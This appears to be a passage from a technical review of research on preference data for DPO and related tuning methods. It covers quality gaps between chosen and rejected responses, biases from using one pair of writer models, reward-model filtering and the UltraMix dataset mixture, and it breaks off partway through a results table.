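In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (NeurIPS 2025), Pan, Cai and colleagues report that the quality of the chosen response matters most in DPO. Their theory describes the model that minimises the DPO loss.

Let $\pi_c$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_r$ that of rejected ones, and suppose the two are independent. Take any two responses $a$ and $b$. The dataset contains $a$ chosen over $b$ with probability $\pi_c(a)\pi_r(b)$, and $b$ chosen over $a$ with probability $\pi_c(b)\pi_r(a)$. Among the pairs that contain both, $a$ therefore wins this share:

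$$\frac{\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)}{\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)+\pi_c(b)\,\pi_r(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_r(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_c(b)}{\pi_r(b)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability that $a$ wins equals this share. That prediction is also a logistic function of a difference, between $\beta$ times the log-ratio of $a$ and $\beta$ times the log-ratio of $b$. Matching the two expressions gives

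$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

DPO raises the probability of the kinds of response that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. It does not raise the probability of a kind that never appears among the chosen responses. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in kinds that are rare among the chosen responses, training on either set should produce similar models.

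A second theorem covers training in which the chosen responses are fixed but the model writes new rejected ones as it trains. When $\beta$ is small, each update is almost the same as an SFT update on the chosen responses plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Pan and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback prompts. SFT on the chosen responses raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 35.8, and this online form of DPO raised it to 37.6. The two methods scored within a point of each other on four other benchmarks.

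To test quality directly, they gathered five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model ranked the responses as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then held one side of the preference pair fixed and changed the other. Each score is the mean of three runs.

| Change to the pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen improves from low to best; rejected stays worst | +10.7 | +3.4 | +0.9 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
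| Rejected declines from high to worst; chosen stays best | +2.9 | +2.3 | +1.4 | +3.5 | +1.4 |

The chosen response mattered clearly more than the rejected response on AlpacaEval 2, but slightly less on IFEval and GSM8K. Pan and colleagues emphasise that scores did not rise steadily as the rejected responses got worse, and on a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant the rejected response made little difference. But on UltraFeedback, the worst rejected responses gave better results than high-quality ones on all five benchmarks.

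The first row of the table also mixes two changes, because improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one the same widens the gap between them. A further experiment separated the two changes. The scores below come from the reward model, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

| What changed | What stayed the same | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98 | Gap of about 3.5 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
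| Chosen score from −6.59 to −3.56 | Gap of about 1.4 | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| Gap from 1.92 to 3.54 | Chosen responses | 31.6 → 33.0 |
| Gap from 1.34 to 4.51 | Chosen responses | 28.4 → 29.2 |

Each one-unit increase in the quality of the chosen response added between 2.3 and 4.0 points, while each one-unit increase in the gap added less than one point. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, but the average gap was never below 1.3. The experiment therefore shows that widening an adequate gap brings little benefit, not that a gap is unnecessary.

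On-policy responses also helped, mainly when the chosen responses were good. Mixing in 10% of pairs with on-policy rejected responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with low-quality ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

### The case for a quality gap between weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn from two responses both worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other. SFT on the better response would make the model worse, but preference tuning on the pair can teach it which changes make a response better.

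The first test of this hypothesis counted bold section headings, which Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 times per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. DPO on pairs in which both responses had three headings hardly changed the average. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but the model went far beyond anything in the data, and it would presumably do the same with an unintended difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

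One realistic test replaced the responses in the Tülu 3 preference data. The original pipeline used models with up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling. The new version labelled responses by model size alone, with one small model writing every chosen response and a smaller one from the same family writing every rejected response.

| Preference data | Mean of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K |
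|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 | 12.2 | 71.3 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 72.5 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 32.8 | 80.4 | 84.2 |

The best of the cheap datasets performed as well as the original. GPT-4o's labels agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of that dataset's pairs, and training with GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average score of 62.9. The recipe also worked on Olmo 2 7B, where the average was 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own preference data.

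Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote chosen responses, has about the same average as the SFT model, 57.5, but beats it on seven of the eleven benchmarks. On MATH it scores 63.1 to the SFT model's 31.2. Some of the improvement could therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The gain on IFEval is harder to explain this way, because Qwen scores only 64.0 there and its responses still helped to raise the SFT model from 71.3 to 78.6. Similarly, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scores 66.2 on GSM8K, and training on its responses raised the SFT model from 76.0 to 79.8.

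Geng and colleagues tested how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses needs to be. They made 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were roughly as good as those of the model being trained, but made little difference beyond that. Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Training on these datasets made the model less likely to write either response. The researchers suspect that it was learning to avoid good answers, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

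They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each classifier is a direction in a space of $d$ dimensions. Its accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one, and equals $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. The student has cosine $\alpha_0$, and the two teachers have $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers, which points partly in the correct direction whenever $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student is very likely to improve if

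$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, n$$

where $n$ measures how closely the teachers' other differences line up with the student's own errors.

For example, a student with $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ is right 80% of the time, and teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 are right 67% and 60% of the time. The left side is then $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so the condition holds when $n$ is below 0.09. If the three classifiers' errors point in random directions, $n$ averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $0.77/\sqrt{d}$. The condition then fails about 12% of the time with 100 dimensions and practically never with 10,000.

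The proof depends on errors being unrelated, but two language models can also differ in systematic ways, such as their formatting.

### Do the two studies disagree?

The formula that Pan and colleagues derived predicts the effect that Geng and colleagues found. Suppose responses differ only in whether they are right, and the SFT model is right 70% of the time, the chosen responses 50% and the rejected ones 30%. With $\beta = 1$, right answers get a weight of $(0.5/0.3) \times 0.7 = 1.17$ and wrong answers $(0.5/0.7) \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The best model under the DPO loss is then right 84% of the time, well above the 50% for the chosen responses. If both sets of responses were better but closer in quality, with the chosen ones right 90% of the time and the rejected ones 85%, the best model would be right only 79% of the time.

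These percentages are only illustrative, since real responses differ in many ways. But they do show that the formula doesn't always limit the model to the quality of the chosen responses.

The experiments also covered different ranges of gaps. Pan and colleagues compared moderate gaps with large ones and saw little benefit from widening them. Geng and colleagues found the same once the gap passed 0.55 on their scale, and saw steep gains only at smaller gaps. Pan and colleagues may not have tested gaps that small, but the two scoring scales have no common unit, so the ranges can't be compared directly.

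Studies disagree about whether it helps to use chosen responses much better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues found little benefit, whereas Pan and colleagues and He and colleagues found large benefits. The choice of benchmarks explains part of this difference. Most of the evidence for better chosen responses comes from LLM-judge benchmarks, while Geng and colleagues averaged eleven tests, only one of which uses a judge. In their results, replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote the chosen responses with the 3-billion one raised AlpacaEval 2 by 20.3 points and the other ten tests by an average of 2.5. Better chosen responses are therefore worth the extra cost if the aim is better chat. For skills with checkable answers, cheap pairs with a clear gap between the two responses may do nearly as well.

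In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron reasoning model on maths problems. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote all the rejected responses, and increasingly capable models wrote the chosen ones. As the models writing the chosen responses improved, maths scores barely changed, but science and coding scores rose steadily. The researchers credit the wider quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. But because the same model wrote all the rejected responses, the gap widened only as the chosen responses got better, so either change could explain the result.

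Lee and colleagues also had one model write both responses and varied only whether the final answers were right. Choosing right answers over wrong ones raised the trained model's maths score from about 71.1% to 73.0%, but all four combinations of right and wrong produced some gain, even wrong answers chosen over right ones. They infer that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But when a wrong answer is chosen over a right one, the chosen response should usually be the worse of the two, so some of the gain may have come from something other than the preference labels.

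### Olmo 3's strong and weak writers

Olmo 3 deliberately used large gaps in quality between chosen and rejected responses. For its reasoning models, Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The SFT model's benchmark average was 70.3. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered it to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. Both changes are far larger than the half-point that noise can plausibly cause in an average of many tests.

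The same chosen responses made the model worse when used alone for SFT, but better when paired with rejected responses for DPO. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO mostly imitates the chosen response. Pan and colleagues found SFT and DPO nearly equivalent, but their rejected responses came from the model itself during training, and their SFT model could still improve a lot on AlpacaEval 2 by imitation, whereas Olmo 3's SFT model had already learned from strong reasoning examples. The Olmo 3 experiment changes both the training method and whether rejected responses are included. It shows that the pairs contained something useful that imitation missed, but not how weak the rejected responses had to be.

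Olmo 3's developers modernised the judge-based method behind the Tülu 3 data, but the new version failed until they made the rejected responses worse. This is probably because strong models now produce responses of similar quality. A judge can still rank them, but the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one, much as when Geng and colleagues paired the largest Qwen models with each other. A recipe that worked with a mixed pool of models in 2024 can therefore stop working when someone replaces the weaker models with better ones.

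This success with very wide gaps seems to conflict with the 5.42-point penalty that He and colleagues measured. They selected individual pairs by score, whereas the Olmo 3 developers selected the models that wrote the responses and accepted whatever gap each pair had. The two studies also used different tasks and models. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

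### When the writer gives away the label

A drawback of using one fixed pair of models to write the responses is that any habit that distinguishes them also predicts the label. The formula Curci and colleagues give for this effect comes from a simple guessing argument.

Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ again be the shares of the chosen and rejected writers' responses that have some feature, such as a bullet list. A guesser sees only this feature. It picks the response with a bullet list, and tosses a coin if both or neither have one. If the two models write independently, there are two ways to guess correctly:

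1. Only the chosen response has the list. This happens with probability $p_c(1-p_r)$, and the guess is always right.
2. The responses are alike. This happens with probability $p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)$, and the guess is right half the time.

Adding the first probability to half of the second gives

$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

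If the feature is more common among rejected responses, the guesser picks the response without it, so the general formula is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|p_c - p_r|$.

If 70% of chosen and 30% of rejected responses have bullet lists, independently of each other, only the chosen response has one in $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ of pairs. Both or neither have one in $0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42$ of pairs, and guessing at random is right for half of those, or 0.21. A guesser who picks the response with a bullet list whenever only one has it, and otherwise guesses at random, is therefore right 70% of the time.

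A developer should compare the two writers' habits within each subject, because an average across subjects can hide differences between them. Suppose the chosen writer uses bullet lists in 90% of its maths responses and 10% of its coding responses, and the rejected writer does the reverse. If there are equal numbers of maths and coding responses, both writers use lists half the time, and the formula gives 50%. But a model that can tell maths from code can use the lists to predict the label correctly 90% of the time.

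Generating responses with a varied pool of models weakens such clues, as Cui and colleagues intended with UltraFeedback, but it doesn't remove a tendency that better models generally share, such as writing longer answers.

To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues took the preference data for Olmo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the responses and an AI judge ranked them. They kept the prompts and generated new responses with five pairs of models, always labelling the larger model's response as chosen. The table shows the average change in benchmark scores.

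| Model in training | Many writers and a judge | One pair of writers (mean of five pairs) | Nine writers, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B (SFT) | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

For Olmo 2 1B, the five pairs gave results between −0.88 and +0.67, so even the best was far behind the judged data. During training, models learned to tell chosen from rejected responses about 27 percentage points more accurately on single-pair data than on the original data, but without matching gains on benchmarks, as would be expected if they were relying on clues about which model wrote each response. Length was an obvious clue in the Qwen and Gemma pairs, where the chosen response was longer more than 80% of the time. The Olmo 2 pairs had no such bias and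 still did poorly, so filtering by length would not have been enough.

The last column shows whether using more writers helps without a judge. The researchers sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark performance and took each chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. This beat the average single pair for three of the four models but stayed well behind the judged data. IFEval showed the largest gains and was also one of the three benchmarks used to rank the writers, so part of the improvement may have come from choosing writers that follow instructions well rather than from variety.

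A single pair of writers could have worked for Olmo 3 because its setup differed from that of Curci and colleagues in several ways. Curci and colleagues trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, most of them from older families. Their writers had reasoning switched off and a limit of 2,048 tokens, while Olmo 3's wrote long chains of reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model may outperform a 0.6-billion one by much more in long reasoning than in short answers, which would make the useful difference between their responses larger relative to differences in style. Curci and colleagues also tested the two Qwen models that Olmo 3 used, and that pair improved Olmo 2 1B by only 0.67 points.

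The comparisons also differ. Olmo 3's gain of 2.6 points is over SFT, so it doesn't show that taking responses from a pair of models works better than choosing them from a judged pool. Olmo 3's developers treated the two kinds of data as complementary. Blank and colleagues traced much of the model's increased sycophancy to the data from the pair of models.

The conflict with Geng and colleagues is harder to explain. Their single pair of writers, Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, matched the original preference data on Olmo 2 7B, a larger sibling of Olmo 2 1B, on which all five of Curci and colleagues' pairs failed. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the conflict, because on the four tests that both studies used for these models, the Qwen pair raised the 7B model's scores by an average of 6.1 points and the original data raised them by 7.0. Curci and colleagues did not try the Qwen pair, so either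 it is unusually good or the writers' habits interfere less with training larger models. Training Olmo 2 1B on the Qwen pair's responses would help show which explanation is right.

Until then, developers who want to avoid the cost of a judge can check, before training, how well a simple classifier predicts the label from length and formatting within each subject. They can also tune the learning rate separately for each dataset. Curci and colleagues found that a rate suitable for the judged data often severely damaged models trained on single-pair data, so comparing the two at one shared rate would exaggerate the difference between them.

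### Pairs with a small quality gap

Many existing datasets contain pairs whose responses are almost equally good. In about half of UltraFeedback's pairs, the judge's ratings of the two responses differ by less than one point. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the size of this ratings gap and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Models trained on pairs with smaller gaps scored lower on AlpacaEval 2. The paper does not report matching the groups for the quality of the chosen response, so the gap may not fully explain the lower scores.

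One explanation is that two similar responses share most of their content, so when DPO makes the rejected response less likely, it can also make the chosen one less likely, even as the loss falls. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

The usual remedy is to discard such pairs, often with a filter based on a reward model. Pang and colleagues propose keeping them for a different kind of training. Their method, MixDPO, works in two stages:

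1. Sort the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest, and run DPO in that order on those with a gap of at least 0.5.
2. Run SFT on the chosen responses from the remaining pairs, of which UltraFeedback has 7,387, or about 12%.

SFT avoids the displacement because it doesn't train the model to make a rejected response less likely. The researchers report that MixDPO did better than ordinary DPO and several of its variants on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. All three use an LLM judge, which leaves MixDPO's effect on maths, coding and factual accuracy unknown.

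Selecting only the pairs with the largest gaps can also work. Lee and colleagues ranked 16,500 pairs of maths responses by the gap in several aspects of reasoning, and training on the top 5,000 pairs matched or beat training on all of them. The most reliable criterion was whether each step followed from the one before.

The benefit of MixDPO's second stage probably depends on the starting model. The Llama 3 8B model in these experiments was weak at chat, scoring only 3.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 after SFT, so it had much to learn by imitating UltraFeedback's chosen responses. Geng and colleagues found that SFT on chosen responses from the weaker models in UltraFeedback lowered the average score of a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from 63.9 to 56.1. For a model that already writes better responses than the dataset's, discarding the small-gap pairs is safer.

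## Comparing, combining and filtering existing datasets

Most developers start from published preference pairs instead of generating new responses for every project. They must decide which datasets to use, whether to merge them, and which pairs to discard. A full training run on every candidate gives the best answer but takes the most compute, so researchers have looked for tests that need less.

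### Measuring a dataset without tuning a language model

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) proposes measuring how different the two responses in a pair are, how much a dataset gains from its size, and how well it withstands wrong labels. It tests these measures on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, a set of Chatbot Arena votes, and the safety dataset SafeRLHF.

Measuring how much the two responses in a pair differ takes the least computation, because it needs no training. A program turns both responses into embeddings and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. HH-RLHF had many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. To test whether similarity matters, Shen and colleagues trained some reward models on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and others on the same number of random pairs. The dissimilar pairs often helped a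 model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more, so a large share of similar pairs is a weak reason to reject a dataset.

To test the effect of dataset size, they trained reward models on growing fractions of each dataset and measured accuracy on held-out pairs. HH-RLHF reached 95% of its final accuracy with 10 to 25% of its pairs, while SafeRLHF needed at least half. This suggests that much of HH-RLHF is redundant for training a reward model. On RewardBench, which covers subjects outside each dataset, adding pairs often failed to improve scores and sometimes lowered them. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. UltraFeedback gave the best chat scores at every size and SafeRLHF the best safety scores, with 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs beating 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

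To measure how well reward models tolerate label noise, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs and retrained the models. The table shows what percentage of its best accuracy each reward model kept when 30% of the labels were swapped.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena votes | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 92.6 |
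| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 84.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 90.7 |

These percentages make the loss in accuracy look small, because random guessing already gets half the pairs right. Shen and colleagues call all four datasets extremely robust to noise, but if a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 93% of it means an accuracy of 65%, a loss of a quarter of its advantage over guessing. At a best accuracy of 65%, the 78.9% in the table would mean 51%, which is almost no advantage.

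Accuracy also hides some of the damage. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability $q$, and a share $p$ of labels is swapped at random. In the noisy data, A wins with probability

$$q' = (1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.3$, $q'$ is 0.66. If $q$ is above one half and $p$ is below it, $q'$ is also above one half, so a reward model that learned the noisy data perfectly would still pick A. But DPO trains a model towards the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{q'}{1-q'}$, and the noise reduces these from 2.20 to 0.66. The tuned model would therefore be trained towards less than a third of the intended log-odds for A, while the accuracy test would show no change. The measured probabilities are consistent with this, as they moved closer to 0.5 when the noise increased.

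Random swaps are also less harmful than most real errors. An annotator who likes long answers consistently errs in their favor, and a model can learn that preference. A model's tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence that it tolerates systematic errors.

The study's main limitation is that Shen and colleagues stopped at the reward model and didn't tune any language models on the four datasets, so it is still unknown whether their measures predict a better chatbot.

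### Small trials on samples of each dataset

In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared 12 public preference datasets by training an SFT version of Gemma 2B separately on up to 10,000 pairs from each. They kept the six datasets whose models scored highest on MT-Bench.

Training on a sample of this size takes little compute, and using equal samples prevents a dataset from scoring higher just because it is larger. But MT-Bench is a poor choice as the only test. It has 80 questions and could separate fewer than a quarter of the model pairs in the earlier comparison of 20 very different models. Twelve versions of one small model will usually be harder to tell apart. The score also measures what a judge prefers in a conversation, so it could easily miss a loss in safety or knowledge. Adding a few ground-truth benchmarks and a safety test would take little extra compute, since the training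 on 10,000 pairs stays the same.

The six datasets that passed the trial contributed very unequally to the resulting mixture of 264,000 pairs. HH-RLHF supplied 38% of the pairs, and a dataset in which people compare summaries of Reddit posts supplied 28%. Two others, one on Python code and one on long conversations, supplied only 3 to 4% each.

*LIONs* also reports that the best value of $\beta$, the DPO setting that controls how close the model stays to its reference model, was about the same across dataset sizes. A sample of 10,000 pairs is therefore enough to tune it. With only 1,000 pairs, changing $\beta$ made no meaningful difference, which suggests that a trial that small would not show which dataset is better either.

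The loss on held-out pairs cannot replace benchmarks in such a trial. Across five DPO runs, the model with the highest held-out accuracy, 69.2%, came fourth on a modified Arena-Hard with a score of 10.7. The model that came first scored 14.8 and had an accuracy of 65.5%, while the model that came second had an accuracy of only 57.4%.

### Testing the data through a reward model

A developer can also train a reward model on a whole dataset and run it on a benchmark such as RewardBench. This avoids generating and judging thousands of answers, but it helps only if a better reward model leads to a better language model.

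Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how well measures of a reward model predict human votes on the language models trained with it. Their paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They used several reward models to label training pairs for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ran DPO on each set, and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena for people to vote on. The best predictor of the votes was how often the reward model agreed with people on individual pairs of responses. Its accuracy in ranking whole language models had almost no predictive value, and RewardBench scores also predicted the votes poorly. A reward model's results in its weakest categories were a better predictor than its average, perhaps because training exploits the reward model's weaknesses.

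*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its items require a reward model to rank one correct response above three wrong ones. Its scores correlate well with performance in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. They are less reliable for PPO, where reward models with low scores gave poor results but high scores didn't guarantee good results, especially if the reward model and the language model had different base models.

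These studies support using a reward-model benchmark to rule out bad reward models, but not to choose between good ones. For example, He and colleagues' specialised reward model beat a general-purpose Llama model on RewardBench but produced worse training data. Judging a dataset by the benchmark score of a reward model trained on it adds another uncertain step, because DPO never uses that reward model.

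### What full comparisons have shown since 2024

Ivison and colleagues made the broadest early comparison with full training runs. They ran DPO on the 13-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 2, using each of 14 datasets in turn, and averaged scores over six skills. The datasets' preference labels came from web forums, human annotators or AI judges. UltraFeedback ranked first when the researchers built its pairs from GPT-4's ratings of separate aspects, such as truthfulness, and the 2023 Chatbot Arena votes ranked last.

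| Change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Best dataset instead of the worst, with DPO | +6.3 on the average |
| Best dataset instead of no preference tuning | +4.2 on the average |
| PPO instead of DPO, over five datasets | +0.7 on the average |
| A larger reward model for PPO | Up to 5 points in maths, little elsewhere |

The first row somewhat overstates the role of data, because the gap between the best and worst of 14 options will normally be wider than the gap between two, and no careful developer would have chosen the worst dataset. But even the gain over no preference tuning is six times the gain from changing the algorithm, so it is safe to conclude that data mattered most in this experiment.

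According to Djuhera and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues concluded from the ranking that synthetic datasets did better than human-labelled ones, and that ratings of several aspects did better than one overall label. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the labelling, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and writers.

The 2024 finding that preference data barely changes knowledge scores still holds. In the later comparison of five datasets, the best one raised MMLU by only 1.2 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen. UltraFeedback is no longer the leading dataset, since the Tülu 3 preference data (TuluDPO) beat it on all eight models in that comparison. But TuluDPO reuses many of UltraFeedback's prompts and its method of rating four aspects, so the method is still useful.

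The advantage of AI labels over human ones is less certain. Djuhera and colleagues used HelpSteer2 to represent human-labelled data, and it did poorly, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. The model received only about 80 updates on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs, compared with more than 2,000 on TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues also built the pairs by averaging five human ratings, including complexity and verbosity, so a longer, more complicated response could be marked as preferred without being more helpful.

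### The UltraMix recipe

UltraMix is the most detailed public attempt to combine existing preference datasets by judging every pair. Djuhera and colleagues started with the five datasets from their comparison, about 440,000 pairs in total, and proceeded as follows:

1. **Annotate.** Llama 3.3 70B labelled each prompt with one of 12 subjects, a difficulty and a quality. Prompt quality means how clear and specific the request is. A reward model called FsfairX scored both responses.
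2. **Filter the pairs.** The researchers kept a pair only if its prompt rated "good" or "excellent", its difficulty was above "very easy", and the chosen response had the higher reward.
3. **Set a minimum reward.** They dropped pairs whose chosen response fell in the lowest 25% of its dataset. For Code-Preference-Pairs they kept only the top 20%, so that code wouldn't dominate.
4. **Remove duplicates.** Where several pairs shared a prompt, they kept the one whose chosen response had the highest reward. This left about 170,000 pairs.
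5. **Add maths and code.** Another 17,000 pairs, in which the chosen response again had the higher reward, brought the total to 187,000.
6. **Add instruction following.** They added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high rewards but only "average" prompts. The final mixture has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO.

The minimum reward in step 3 assumes that scores for different prompts are comparable, which is doubtful. FsfairX was trained with the Bradley-Terry model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, so any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels out, as in the derivation of DPO. This training doesn't force the scores for a maths problem and a poem onto the same scale. A single minimum for all prompts may therefore remove some subjects more than others, regardless of the quality of their responses. Step 2 doesn't have this problem because it compares two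 responses to the same prompt.

### Who is wrong when a reward model rejects the label?

The order check in step 2 removed many pairs. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the reward model agreed with the label on only 70 to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected response often contains a planted bug. FsfairX agreed with the label on only about 75% of UltraFeedback's pairs, even though UltraFeedback was part of its training data.

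Djuhera and colleagues treat disagreement between a reward model and a dataset's labels mainly as a sign of bad labels. Yu and colleagues attribute it to the reward model instead. They scored their 264,000 pairs with a different reward model, which agreed with 67.7% of the labels, and concluded that roughly 30% of its scores might be inaccurate. They kept the original ratings wherever a dataset had them.

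Agreement alone can't settle this. Suppose the labels are right with probability $a$ and the reward model with probability $b$, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If the dataset's labels and the reward model are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 74.5% of pairs, close to what Djuhera and colleagues found. Half of the disagreements are then label errors, and the other half are correctly labeled pairs that the check throws away. The share of correct labels among the remaining pairs rises to $0.85^2/0.745$, or 97%. A mediocre reward model can thus clean a dataset well, although it discards about a quarter of the data.

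Filtering helps less if the reward model makes the same mistakes as the labels. If both favour long answers, the filter will keep mislabelled pairs in which the worse response is longer. Djuhera and colleagues compared FsfairX with a second reward model on two datasets and found similar distributions of reward differences. This comparison is limited because two reward models can produce the same distribution while disagreeing about which pairs are mislabelled. Counting the pairs on which both models contradict the label would be more informative.

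Training on filtered data provides better evidence. Djuhera and colleagues applied only the order check to each of the five datasets and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the results. The average score rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points in all ten cases. Each figure comes from a single run, but small gains in all ten are unlikely to be luck. Removing a quarter of the pairs at random would not normally help, so some of the discarded pairs were probably harmful.

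On HelpSteer3-Preference, selecting pairs by the size of the reward gap did worse than checking their order. Averaged over the 12 leaderboard tests, the order check raised the scores of Llama and Qwen by 0.5 and 0.3 points, while keeping only pairs with large gaps lowered them by 0.9 and 0.6.

A similar comparison on the UltraMix sources is unusable. Qwen's reported scores for the gap filter are within 0.03 points of its TuluDPO scores on all 14 benchmarks, which is implausible for two different training sets. The scores for the gap and quality filters combined are identical to those for the 170,000-pair mixture.

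### Why the first version fell short

On Llama, the 170,000-pair version barely beat TuluDPO overall and scored lower on several tests that matter to users: HumanEval (65.6 vs. 67.2), MATH (21.2 vs. 22.7) and IFEval (79.4 vs. 80.4). On Qwen, it scored 4.4 points higher on MATH but again lower on code and IFEval.

Djuhera and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information-seeking and reasoning prompts, which they regard as the source of instruction following. But the paper gives two incompatible sets of subject shares. The main text and an appendix agree on TuluDPO, while the table they base this explanation on gives quite different figures.

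| Subject | TuluDPO, text and appendix | TuluDPO, diagnosis | 170k version, appendix | 170k version, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 48.6% | 31.4% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 19.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Maths | 16.7% | 5.3% | 18.6% | 24.8% |
| Coding | 12.4% | 12.7% | 21.5% | 17.3% |

Information seeking lost 20 percentage points according to the diagnosis table, but only seven according to the appendix. The researchers argue that the number of coding pairs matters more than their share. That number fell from about 35,000 to 29,000 in the diagnosis table, which would fit the lower scores. But it rose from about 34,000 to 37,000 in the appendix, and if those figures are right, a shortage of coding pairs can't be the reason.

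The account of the additions has a similar problem. The main text describes the 17,000 extra pairs as maths and code, but the appendix describes them as high-reward pairs from all five datasets. The final 3,000 pairs supposedly raised Llama's average from 55.4 to 56.0. Yet the reported sources of each version imply that, in this step, pairs from TuluDPO rose by about 12,000 and pairs from UltraFeedback fell by about 9,000. Removing duplicates again after each addition could have replaced one dataset's version of a prompt with another's. Whatever the cause, more than 3,000 pairs changed, so the gain can't safely be credited to adding a small amount of instruction-following data.

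### Does UltraMix beat TuluDPO?

The final mixture had the highest average score for each of the eight models, 1.1 to 2.5 points above TuluDPO. The table gives the results for the two main models, including results for TuluDPO with only the order check applied. The last column leaves out TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which Llama gained most.

| Preference data | Qwen, all 14 tests | Llama, all 14 tests | Llama, without TruthfulQA |
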